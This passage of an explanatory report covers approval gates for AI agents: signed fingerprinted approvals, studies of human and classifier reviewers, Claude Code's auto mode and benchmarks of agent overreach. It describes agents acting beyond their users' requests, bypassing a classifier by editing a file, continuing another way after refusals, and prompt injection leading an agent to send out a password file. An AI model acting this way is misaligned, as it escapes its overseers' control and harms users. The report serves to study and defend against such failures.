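The manager may take an hour to answer, so the pause has to survive a restart. The gateway stores the proposed refund, computes its fingerprint and gives the agent only a request number, A-311. The harness saves the conversation and stops. In AWS's workflow service, the paused run issues a token to a separate approval application, which uses it to resume or end the run once the reviewer has decided. An agent that waits inside its running program is more fragile. On another AWS service, for example, the session ends after 15 minutes if the wait keeps the program from answering routine health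 checks.

The approval application saves the material the manager will need, such as the order and the customer's message, and then sends a notification. At 14:31 the manager reads the request on a phone and approves it. The phone signs the request number and the refund's fingerprint with a private key that the agent's machine does not have.

Half an hour has passed, so the policy decision point checks the request again. Under Saha's draft, the approval must be granted, unexpired, unused and for an equivalent action. Otherwise the decision point treats the request as if nobody had approved it. The verdict also depends on conditions that may have changed while the manager was deciding, such as the day's remaining refund budget and whether someone has used the emergency stop. The shop should add a check that no colleague has refunded the order in the meantime.

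The gateway then marks A-311 as used and sends the refund it stored at 14:02, even if the agent supplies different arguments when it resumes. It has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step, or two copies of the request arriving together could both pass. If the gateway crashes before the payment company replies, the approval stays marked as used.

The log now contains these entries:

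| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Refund of $900.00 on order 4398 to the original card; rules version 12; approval required; request A-311, fingerprint 7be4… |
| 14:02:12 | Notification of A-311 to the manager; expiry at 16:02 |
| 14:31:40 | Approval of A-311 with the manager's key; copy of the request as it appeared on the phone |
| 14:31:41 | A-311 valid, now used; refund allowed |
| 14:31:43 | Payment company's reply: refund 50191 accepted, $900.00 |

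AWS also recommends logging any escalation and the time of the notification, from which the owner can work out how quickly the manager answered.

### Refusal, expiry and silence

If the manager refuses, the gateway closes the request and the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call. Including a short reason helps, because an agent told only that the call failed may try again or propose two refunds of $450, each below the limit.

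*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) lists resistance to repeated requests as one property an approval system needs. The paper's gateway merges identical requests, allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. To catch split payments, it also counts the agent's actions over time. By default, more than five changes or $200 within ten minutes triggers a new approval request, even if the user has given standing permission.

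The shop needs two time limits, one for how long a request may wait for an answer and one for how long an approval stays valid. If the manager approves the refund at 14:31 but the server is down until the next morning, the approval should no longer count, because by then the customer may have found the loose plug and withdrawn the complaint.

The software should never treat a lack of response as approval. AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer or a more senior person after a set time, and blocking the action if they don't respond either. Meanwhile, the agent can tell the customer that the refund is awaiting a decision and continue with other orders.

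### An approval the agent cannot produce

According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. They compare the approval to the second step of a login, where a one-time code adds security because a thief who has the password doesn't have the code. The code adds no security if the victim types both the password and the code into the same fake web page, because the thief then gets both.

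A "yes" in the agent's chat window has the same weakness, because whoever controls the agent can write the question and perhaps the answer. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, July 2026), a draft posted by the IETF, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft also requires a verifiable grant from the authorization server, the service that issues access rights. The server can send a notification to the user's phone and issue the grant only after the user approves there. This is why the chat confirmation didn't count in the case of the external emails.

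The protocol the draft suggests for the phone notification fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task, and Kasselman and colleagues say that more design work may be necessary. Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft's minimum list of log fields includes the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, so a log could meet the minimum by recording "refund, approved" without the amount. An IETF working group adopted the draft in September under a new name.

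To meet the first requirement, the shop must run the approval application on a machine the agent can't log in to and keep the signing key only on the manager's phone. The shop must also register the phone before the agent starts work. Otherwise the agent might register its own key in the manager's name and approve its own refunds.

A signature from the phone is also useful evidence later, because outsiders can check it. Kodathala and colleagues read the interfaces of ten software packages for building or running agents, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangGraph and OpenClaw, and found that none produces an approval record that a third party can verify. The packages store approvals as unsigned values in the saved run, so an accountant who finds "approved: true" has to trust everyone who could have edited that file. One of the ten has no built-in approval step, and the team did not examine Claude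 Code, Codex or Cursor.

The phone's security hardware signs the fingerprint without displaying the request it stands for, so a valid signature proves that the manager's phone approved A-311, but not what the screen showed. The accountant has to trust that the page displayed the request correctly.

### An approval for exactly one action

European payment law offers a template for the second requirement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) contains a rule called dynamic linking, which prevents a thief from taking the code for a €40 bookshop payment and using it to send €4,000 elsewhere. Kodathala and colleagues show that each of the rule's main requirements has a counterpart for agents.

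| Rule for online payments | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|
| The payer sees the amount and the payee. | The reviewer sees everything that determines the effect of the call. |
| The code is specific to that amount and payee. | The signature covers a fingerprint of the whole call. |
| Any change to the amount or payee makes the code invalid. | The gateway refuses a call with a different fingerprint. |
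| The bank accepts the code only once. | The gateway accepts the approval only once. |
| A breach of one security element must not compromise the others. | An attacker who controls the agent still lacks the reviewer's key. |

Each approval includes an expiry time and a random value that never repeats, so nobody can present an old signature as a new one.

Agents' actions are harder to cover with a fingerprint than payments because more details can matter. The effect of an email depends on the text, the attachments and every recipient, including those on blind copy. The fingerprint therefore has to cover all arguments in a fixed encoding, as it does for a log entry. File paths can contain links. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway follows these links before it computes the fingerprint, if it runs on the machine that holds the files.

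Calls with the same fingerprint can do different things. If the manager approves "run cleanup.py", the agent could edit the script before running it without changing the fingerprint, unless the fingerprint also covers the script's contents. Covering the contents would not have saved the files in the junctions case, because the links were inside the folder that the script was supposed to delete.

The drafts tie approvals to actions less strictly. Saha's draft requires the action to be "equivalent" to the approved one and relies on the gateway to carry out the action it asked about. A signed permit containing a fingerprint of the exact action is planned. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived transaction tokens, which carry details such as the amount and stop working if someone changes those details. These tokens protect a request as it passes between the services behind a tool, so they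 complement the manager's approval but don't replace it.

### What the reviewer sees

The shop's payment company expects amounts in cents, so the raw request for the espresso machine contains "amount: 90000" and a payment number. A manager who sees only this might not notice an extra zero, and couldn't tell who receives the money. A better request describes the effect:

- Refund $900.00 to the card that paid for order 4398.
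- The customer paid $900.00 on 3 November. There are no earlier refunds on this order.
- The shop can't reverse this refund without the customer's consent.
- Written by the agent, may be false: "Customer reports that the machine has never heated up."

Trusted software, such as the gateway, should produce the first three lines from the stored call and the shop's own records. If the agent writes them, the manager approves a description that may not match the call.

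Kodathala and colleagues put all recipients in the title of the request, display invisible characters, and warn the reviewer if a long value has been cut short or a command contains an embedded program. They hide the agent's explanation until the reviewer opens it. For a deletion, the software can't rely on the arguments alone and also has to count the rows or files that will be deleted.

The team tested this kind of display on 15 language models acting as reviewers in place of people. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly suspicious. The models saw each request once as the agent described it and once as the gateway displayed it.

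| | Agent's description | Gateway's display |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 16% |

In one harmful request, the agent asked to email a report to the user's boss, as instructed, but also to send a blind copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when the agent's description left out the copy, and all 15 refused it when the gateway's display listed both recipients.

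The 30% partly reflects how the team built the test. Several of the false descriptions contained nothing suspicious, so no reviewer could have caught them. The 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is probably too high for ordinary use, because the test messages contained placeholders such as "<report placeholder>", which were visible only in the gateway's display. Reviewers cited the placeholder in 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests, and without those the rate would have been about 2%.

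Removing the agent's explanation from the gateway's display barely changed the models' decisions. A person in a hurry might still read only the explanation, which is usually the easiest part to understand. The study had no human participants, so it didn't test this.

Products vary in how much information their approval requests display. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or everyday use, based on public documentation up to April 2026. ChatGPT's Actions and the agent Manus asked for permission with almost no context. Claude Code displayed the raw command by default, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't. Gemini CLI and Microsoft's Agent Framework added an explanation of the risk. Claude Code also displayed proposed file edits as a "diff", a list of the lines that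 would change. The systems mostly gave the most information for file changes and plans, and the least for requests to run a single command, which were far more common.

### One action, a plan, a batch or a standing permission

Of the 21 systems in the survey, 15 ask a person to approve actions while the agent works. Sixteen let the owner limit which tools, files or networks the agent can use, and 14 support written rules. Some products have changed since April. For instance, Claude Code now uses its automated reviewer by default, according to an Anthropic announcement that Kodathala and colleagues cite.

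Most of the 15 systems request approval for one command or tool call at a time, which is the easiest unit to tie to a fingerprint. Larger units mean fewer interruptions, but the reviewer learns less about each action.

| Unit | Example from the shop | What the approval has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Refund $900 on order 4398 | Every argument |
| Plan | Raise the prices of all kettles by 5% | The products, the largest change and the tools allowed |
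| Batch | Refund 40 buyers of a recalled toaster | Every order and amount on the list |
| Standing permission | Reorder boxes from the usual supplier, up to $50 at a time | The supplier, the limits and an end date |
| Two-person approval | Delete the table of orders | Every argument, with two signatures |

#### Plans

Devin, a programming agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code changes. A plan in ordinary language can't be matched exactly to the calls that follow, so the software has to translate it into limits. Otherwise, the approval covers whatever the agent takes the plan to mean. If the manager approves a 5% price rise for kettles and the agent then tries to change the price of a toaster, the gateway should send a new request.

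#### Batches

Payment law already covers batches. The European Banking Authority's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments*, a reply to the Central Bank of Malta, says the code for a batch of payments must be linked to every account number, even when there might be thousands. Changing, adding or deleting any account number must make the code invalid. The shop can meet the same standard with one fingerprint of the complete list of toaster refunds. If the agent later finds a 41st buyer, the manager has to approve a new list or a separate refund.

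This guarantees that the list stays the same, but not that the manager has read all 40 lines. The display should therefore show the total and put unusual entries first, such as a refund larger than the price of the toaster.

#### Standing permissions

The European payment rules also allow some payments without a new check. A payer can skip it for payees on a trusted list, but has to pass the full check to create or change the list. Online payments of up to €30 can skip the check as long as the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

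Kodathala and colleagues' gateway offers a similar choice, "allow similar", when the user approves a request. Later requests may then differ only in the amount, up to a limit, and in free text such as a message, while recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses must stay the same. The permission covers one tool in one session, expires at a set time, and limits the number of uses and the total amount. This would suit the orders for boxes within a single session, but not small refunds to many customers, because each goes to a different account. For the refunds, the shop would need a general rule in its policy, which someone can review before it takes effect.

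AWS recommends that owners be able to revoke any standing permission, and that risky actions either be ineligible for one or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. It advises against permitting all future actions of one type without limiting their arguments, because this removes all human oversight of those actions.

Many products make it easier to widen an agent's permissions than to narrow them. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the most common way to reduce interruptions was an "always allow" button, and each click on it lets the agent do more without asking. They found only two systems with a way to narrow permissions again, OpenClaw and Cursor's administrator policy, although Claude Code's users can also edit its settings file. Owners of these products should periodically review the accumulated permissions and delete those that nobody needs.

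#### Two reviewers

AWS lists approval by several reviewers as one option for risky actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If there are two reviewers, both should sign the same fingerprint with their own keys, and the gateway should hold the action until it has both signatures. If the first reviewer changes an argument, which the agent framework LangChain allows, the fingerprint changes and both have to approve the new version.

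The shop should also decide who may be the second reviewer. If the manager told the agent to delete the table, the owner is a better choice than the manager's assistant. The second reviewer should see the full request before learning how the first one decided, because someone who knows a colleague approved it may read it less carefully.

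## How often human and automated reviewers stop dangerous actions

The gateway accepts the shop manager's signature on a $900 refund even if the manager didn't read the request, so the protection an approval gate gives depends on the judgment of its reviewer, whether a person or a model. The main measure of a reviewer is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer stops. It means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks, because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate.

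### A test of 1,053 people and one classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with the automated reviewer in Claude Code, a model that Anthropic calls a classifier. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text changed.

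The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed six that a tester had refused.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either reviewer could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. A person alone caught 13.6%, while the classifier alone caught only about half a percentage point less than the two together, a difference of one command in every 175 sessions.

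The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they caught only six. Some of these commands may have looked harmless. An owner who adds a second reviewer therefore can't rely on multiplying the two miss rates to estimate how many dangerous commands will get past both.

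Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, although Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even early in a session testers approved about five dangerous commands out of six.

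The testers were not working on their own code, had no customers to lose, and could reasonably assume that a research vendor wouldn't let them destroy anything valuable. They also didn't know the project, so they were less likely to recognise an important file. Someone in Crane's position, with the bookings of several rental firms in the database, would probably have read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the shop's manager would stop a bad refund. It is much better evidence that even a professional tester can miss a plainly dangerous command when the prompt for it appears among routine ones. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either reviewer in this study.

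Another experiment with nothing at stake produced a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of such actions.

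So the lack of real consequences can't by itself explain the 13.6%. Yan's participants had an easier job. They read descriptions in plain language instead of commands, they had just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do, and they should have refused more than a third of the actions. The actions they should have refused were also mostly unwanted rather than dangerous. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time.

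Yan also tested whether people decide better when they see fewer requests. For a second group of 44 participants, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent them the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the group that judged all 18. A third group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, but the difference was similar among those who joined at the start. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

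### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. In March, the company put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how well people review, although it looks alarming next to the testers' results. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only that one would approve 99.9%. Real users refuse 30 in a thousand, which may or may not include the dangerous one. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but also suspects that many users approve by reflex. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a test with a known right answer, like the planted command.

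Plans are easier to judge than commands because they are written in ordinary language, come before the work starts, and deal with matters on which the user is likely to have an opinion. The 39% rejection rate is strong evidence that people don't automatically approve whatever an agent proposes. But it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans, since a user who rejects a plan may just want a different design.

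Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which surveyed 203 developers in August and September. 65% said they interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood the task, 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 34% because it is about to run a risky command. Developers seem more ready to correct what an agent is trying to achieve than to check the commands it uses.

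The survey also asked how often developers approve seven types of action without close review, and 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This difference could be due to chance.

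Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts without close review. Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check.

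These survey answers are self-reported. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, since a familiar command in a test folder needs little review. Some developers may also have been watching the agent's work instead of studying the approval prompts, as 57% said they watch its output and step in when necessary. Few of them could check afterwards what they had approved, because only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

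For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permission requests, where they could choose several answers.

| How practitioners handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
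| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more rights | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

So nearly half think of themselves as careful readers. The testers' 13.6% is a reason for some caution about that, though the two studies involved different people, and someone can read a command carefully without recognising what it does. Salerno and colleagues think the share who said they had become less careful is probably too low, because it is self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then stopped caring after a run of similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver some work, didn't read what the agent produced. The researchers conclude that software should not treat repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants, because the user may only be tired or facing a deadline.

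Older research supports this. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to monitor a system they no longer operate, and that the less often the system fails, the less practice they get at catching its failures. Later studies, which both surveys review, found that people monitor a machine less closely when they are busy with something else, and that they pay less attention to a security warning each time it reappears. The studies also found that phone users paid limited attention to the permissions apps requested and often misunderstood them. In 2015, a brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues found that attention faded more slowly when the warning's appearance changed. Varying a prompt's appearance may help people notice it, but they still have to understand the command in it.

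### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In auto mode, the classifier answers Claude Code's permission prompts in place of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to "clear out the old product photos", and the agent proposes a command that deletes a whole folder in the shop's cloud storage. Deciding whether to run the command takes up to four steps.

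1. Allow rules. Besides reads and edits inside the project folder, commands that the developer has chosen always to allow run without any check, such as a program that tidies the layout of code. Auto mode sets aside rules that would allow almost anything, such as "run any Python script", because the classifier would then never receive the most dangerous commands. No rule covers the deletion, so it goes to the classifier.
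2. A fast first stage. The model outputs a single yes or no, without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt, and a mass deletion is likely to make it do so. Most calls pass at this stage and run at once.
3. A reasoning second stage. If the first stage flags a call, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before it decides. Here it checks the deletion against the block rules, the exceptions to them and the developer's own words. The developer asked for the removal of old photos, but not of that folder.
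4. After a block. The agent receives the refusal and the reason as the result of its call, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. It might then delete only the photos it can identify, or ask the developer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running where there is no user to ask, it stops.

The last step limits the damage from false alarms, since a wrongly blocked agent can usually finish the job another way. But the agent may also look for another way after a justified refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from Codex and found that it stopped asking and continued a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the earlier refusals.

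The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It removes the results because outsiders can plant instructions in web pages and files. If instructions on a web page lead the agent to send a password file to an outside address, the classifier can still reject the transfer because the user never asked for it.

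This protection can also hide useful evidence from the classifier. The agent may have listed the photo folder and found customer invoices in it, but the classifier doesn't receive the listing because it is the result of a call. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to judge. The classifier missed the fewest cases when it received only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since begun to supply a few selected facts, such as the project's current Git status before a Git command that could discard unsaved work.

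### False alarms, misses and flagged sessions

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show what the second stage gains and loses.

| Test set | What the figures measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

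The reasoning stage cut false alarms on the ordinary calls from about 850 to 40, but it also more than doubled the share of real overreach that got through, to about nine cases in 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

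In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, a user wrote "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history on a shared server. In other cases, the user had only approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

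These figures are out of date because Anthropic has since changed both the model and its rules. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands in the August study, but those were meant to be clearly dangerous, so the lower figure doesn't prove that it has improved on cases like the 52. Outside testers have also attacked the classifier, and it missed fewer attacks after Anthropic strengthened it in response.

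Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A severity of 10 meant permanent damage to a whole company, and 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm of severity 7 or more occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which a person approved the actions and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

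Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions but three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual ones (6.3% of 100) and seven auto-mode ones (2.4% of 300) would contain serious harm. Auto mode would then have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. Nothing suggests that the real flagging rates differ this way, but readers can't rule it out from the published figures.

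Users also chose their own mode at that time, so people who turned on auto mode may have had better backups, more experience or safer tasks than those who kept the prompts. The comparison is consistent with the controlled study, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Independent tests with vague requests produced far worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine work on computing infrastructure, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The set, AmPermBench, covers cancelling jobs, restarting services, and deleting old files and code branches. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to act on. Similar items nearby belonged to other people or to a live system.

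In auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 would have affected items outside the allowed set, and 115 of those went ahead, a miss rate of 81.0%.

The misses had two causes. In 51 cases the classifier never received the action, because the agent had edited a file inside the project folder. For example, when the usual command for deleting a stored item wasn't available, the agent opened the file that listed the items and removed the entry. Being able to review such an edit in version control doesn't help much if the file controls a running system. Of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach the classifier, it allowed 64, or 70.3%. It blocked 31.9% of the safe actions, slightly more than the 29.7% of unsafe ones it blocked.

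As Ji and colleagues point out, the 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured overreach that occurred in its employees' normal work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately puts forbidden items next to permitted ones and describes the task loosely. A model decided which actions were unsafe, and a person who rechecked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

It is unclear whether any reviewer could have judged these cases correctly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks in November with newer versions of three programming agents. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and the reviewer in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. But the researchers found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's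 request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files in a range of tickets without mentioning that they meant only their own files.

The team then added one sentence to each request to state the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. It showed the same reviewers the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
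|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits in one sentence reduced both kinds of error, which making the reviewer stricter or more lenient could not have done. It also changed the agents' behavior. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. But the sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were all complete and correct. Real users would sometimes forget a limit, and nobody has tested what happens when they do.

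Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to answer any of the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. Claude Code's usual reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16, so small differences between products mean little.

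A reviewer that knows the limits may still lack the information to apply them. For example, a command to cancel job 7731 doesn't identify the job's owner, so a reviewer that can't read earlier results can't apply a rule about ownership. When Yang and colleagues gave nine models the limits, the models missed 60% of the forbidden job cancellations without the earlier results and 4% with them. This is a strong argument for showing a reviewer what the agent has read, but it conflicts with Anthropic's reasons for hiding this information. The tests did not include planted instructions, so they don't measure how much the extra information would weaken protection against them.

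The other problem appeared in Codex, whose reviewer rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. Its reasons nearly always mentioned that the action was small or easy to reverse. A reviewer can rate an action as poorly authorized and still approve it, unless its rules specify which rating decides the outcome.

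On vague requests like these, the person who gave the instruction has an advantage over any model because they know which jobs or files they meant. But they can use that knowledge only if the approval prompt shows whose items the command will affect. Neither research team tested people on these tasks. The results also suggest using the person's knowledge earlier, in the instruction itself. The shop's developer could write "only photos from before 2024, and nothing outside the photo folder" once at the start, which would give both the agent and its reviewer a definite rule to follow.

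### Commands whose text hides their effect

A clear request and a careful reader don't help if a dangerous command looks harmless. For example, the standard command for clearing a project's temporary files deletes whatever is listed in a settings file in the project, which could include the source code.

*"Shall We Approve?"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a reviewer that decides whether to allow an agent's command after the command has run. Caper saves the state of the agent's sandbox and cuts off the network before running the command. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where it tried to connect, then gives a model a short report of these effects. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

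The researchers extended Zhong and colleagues' test of routine commands that do hidden damage to 102 tasks, and paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless versions. As expected, reviewers that relied on the text tended to block both versions, since the requests were identical.

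The team designed these tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from an existing benchmark with more varied kinds of harm, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and 14.8% with the best of the other systems. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but it ran with other companies' models, so the results don't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. Like YoloFS, Caper isn't suited to refunds or emails.

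### High-stakes changes

Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it had written that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, but suits people who would otherwise run an agent with no checks.

The advice may still be sound even though the classifier did much better than people in that study, because the testers were answering one prompt among dozens, on a project that wasn't theirs. An owner who must approve the deletion of a live database gets a rare request about a system they know, and they know whether they asked for it. AmPermBench suggests that this last piece of knowledge is what the classifier most often lacks. It seems reasonable to expect owners to catch a higher share of dangerous actions than the testers did, but none of these studies measured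 that. Bainbridge's argument is a reason to doubt it, because a person who sees only a few requests, nearly all of them correct, gets little practice at spotting the bad one.

The kitchen shop could test this by copying Anthropic's method. Every few weeks, the gateway would send the manager a fake request, such as a $900 refund to a card that wasn't used for the order, and record the answer without moving any money.

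## What approval gates cost and how many to have

The kitchen shop could learn from fake requests how often its manager catches a bad refund, but the owner also needs to know the gate's drawbacks. The agent stops until it gets an answer from the manager, who has to read the request and then get back to the interrupted work. The manager will also refuse some proper refunds. People who get tired of answering may switch the gate off altogether.

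### Waiting and interruptions

Automated review removes most of the waiting, so its results give a rough idea of how much approval prompts slow work down. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

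An agent that works nine times longer between approval prompts may produce only about 42% more. If it works for two minutes between prompts and its user takes one minute to answer each, it is working two-thirds of the time. Increasing the gap to 18 minutes raises that to 95%. The gain is larger when nobody is there to answer. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. If the agent had needed approval, it would have stopped at the first prompt and waited all night.

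Neither of Anthropic's figures isolates the effect of approval prompts. The customers behind the 25% figure chose auto mode, and people with long tasks and well-tested projects had the most reason to choose it, so these customers might have submitted more changes anyway. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier work, and the number of pull requests doesn't show how useful the changes were. The ninefold figure covers all use of Claude Code, but people may hand over longer jobs once they expect fewer stops.

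The burden on people is harder to measure. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports what 12 daily users of agents said they do while an agent works. Ten often watched it to catch mistakes, which tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to another task, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. One said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". These users were mostly waiting for results, not approval requests, but an agent that may request approval at any moment creates the same difficulty, because its user can neither leave nor focus on something else.

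Answering a request takes little time by comparison. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, participants who approved every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. At $60 an hour, each answer costs 13 cents. But these participants were already looking at the screen and had nothing else to do.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates these costs in a mathematical model of several agents that share one person. The model charges κ for notifying the person, η for the answer, and w for each period in which a task is unfinished. A request that holds up its task for T periods therefore costs κ + η + wT. If the person is available with probability a in each period, T averages 1/a.

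Suppose the shop's manager looks at the phone in one quarter-hour out of four, so a request waits about an hour. If each quarter-hour of delay costs 25 cents in customers' patience, the wait costs $1. The interruption adds 80 cents and reading the request adds 20 cents, for a total of $2. Reading is the smallest part, so a shorter approval screen would save the shop very little.

### Harmless actions refused

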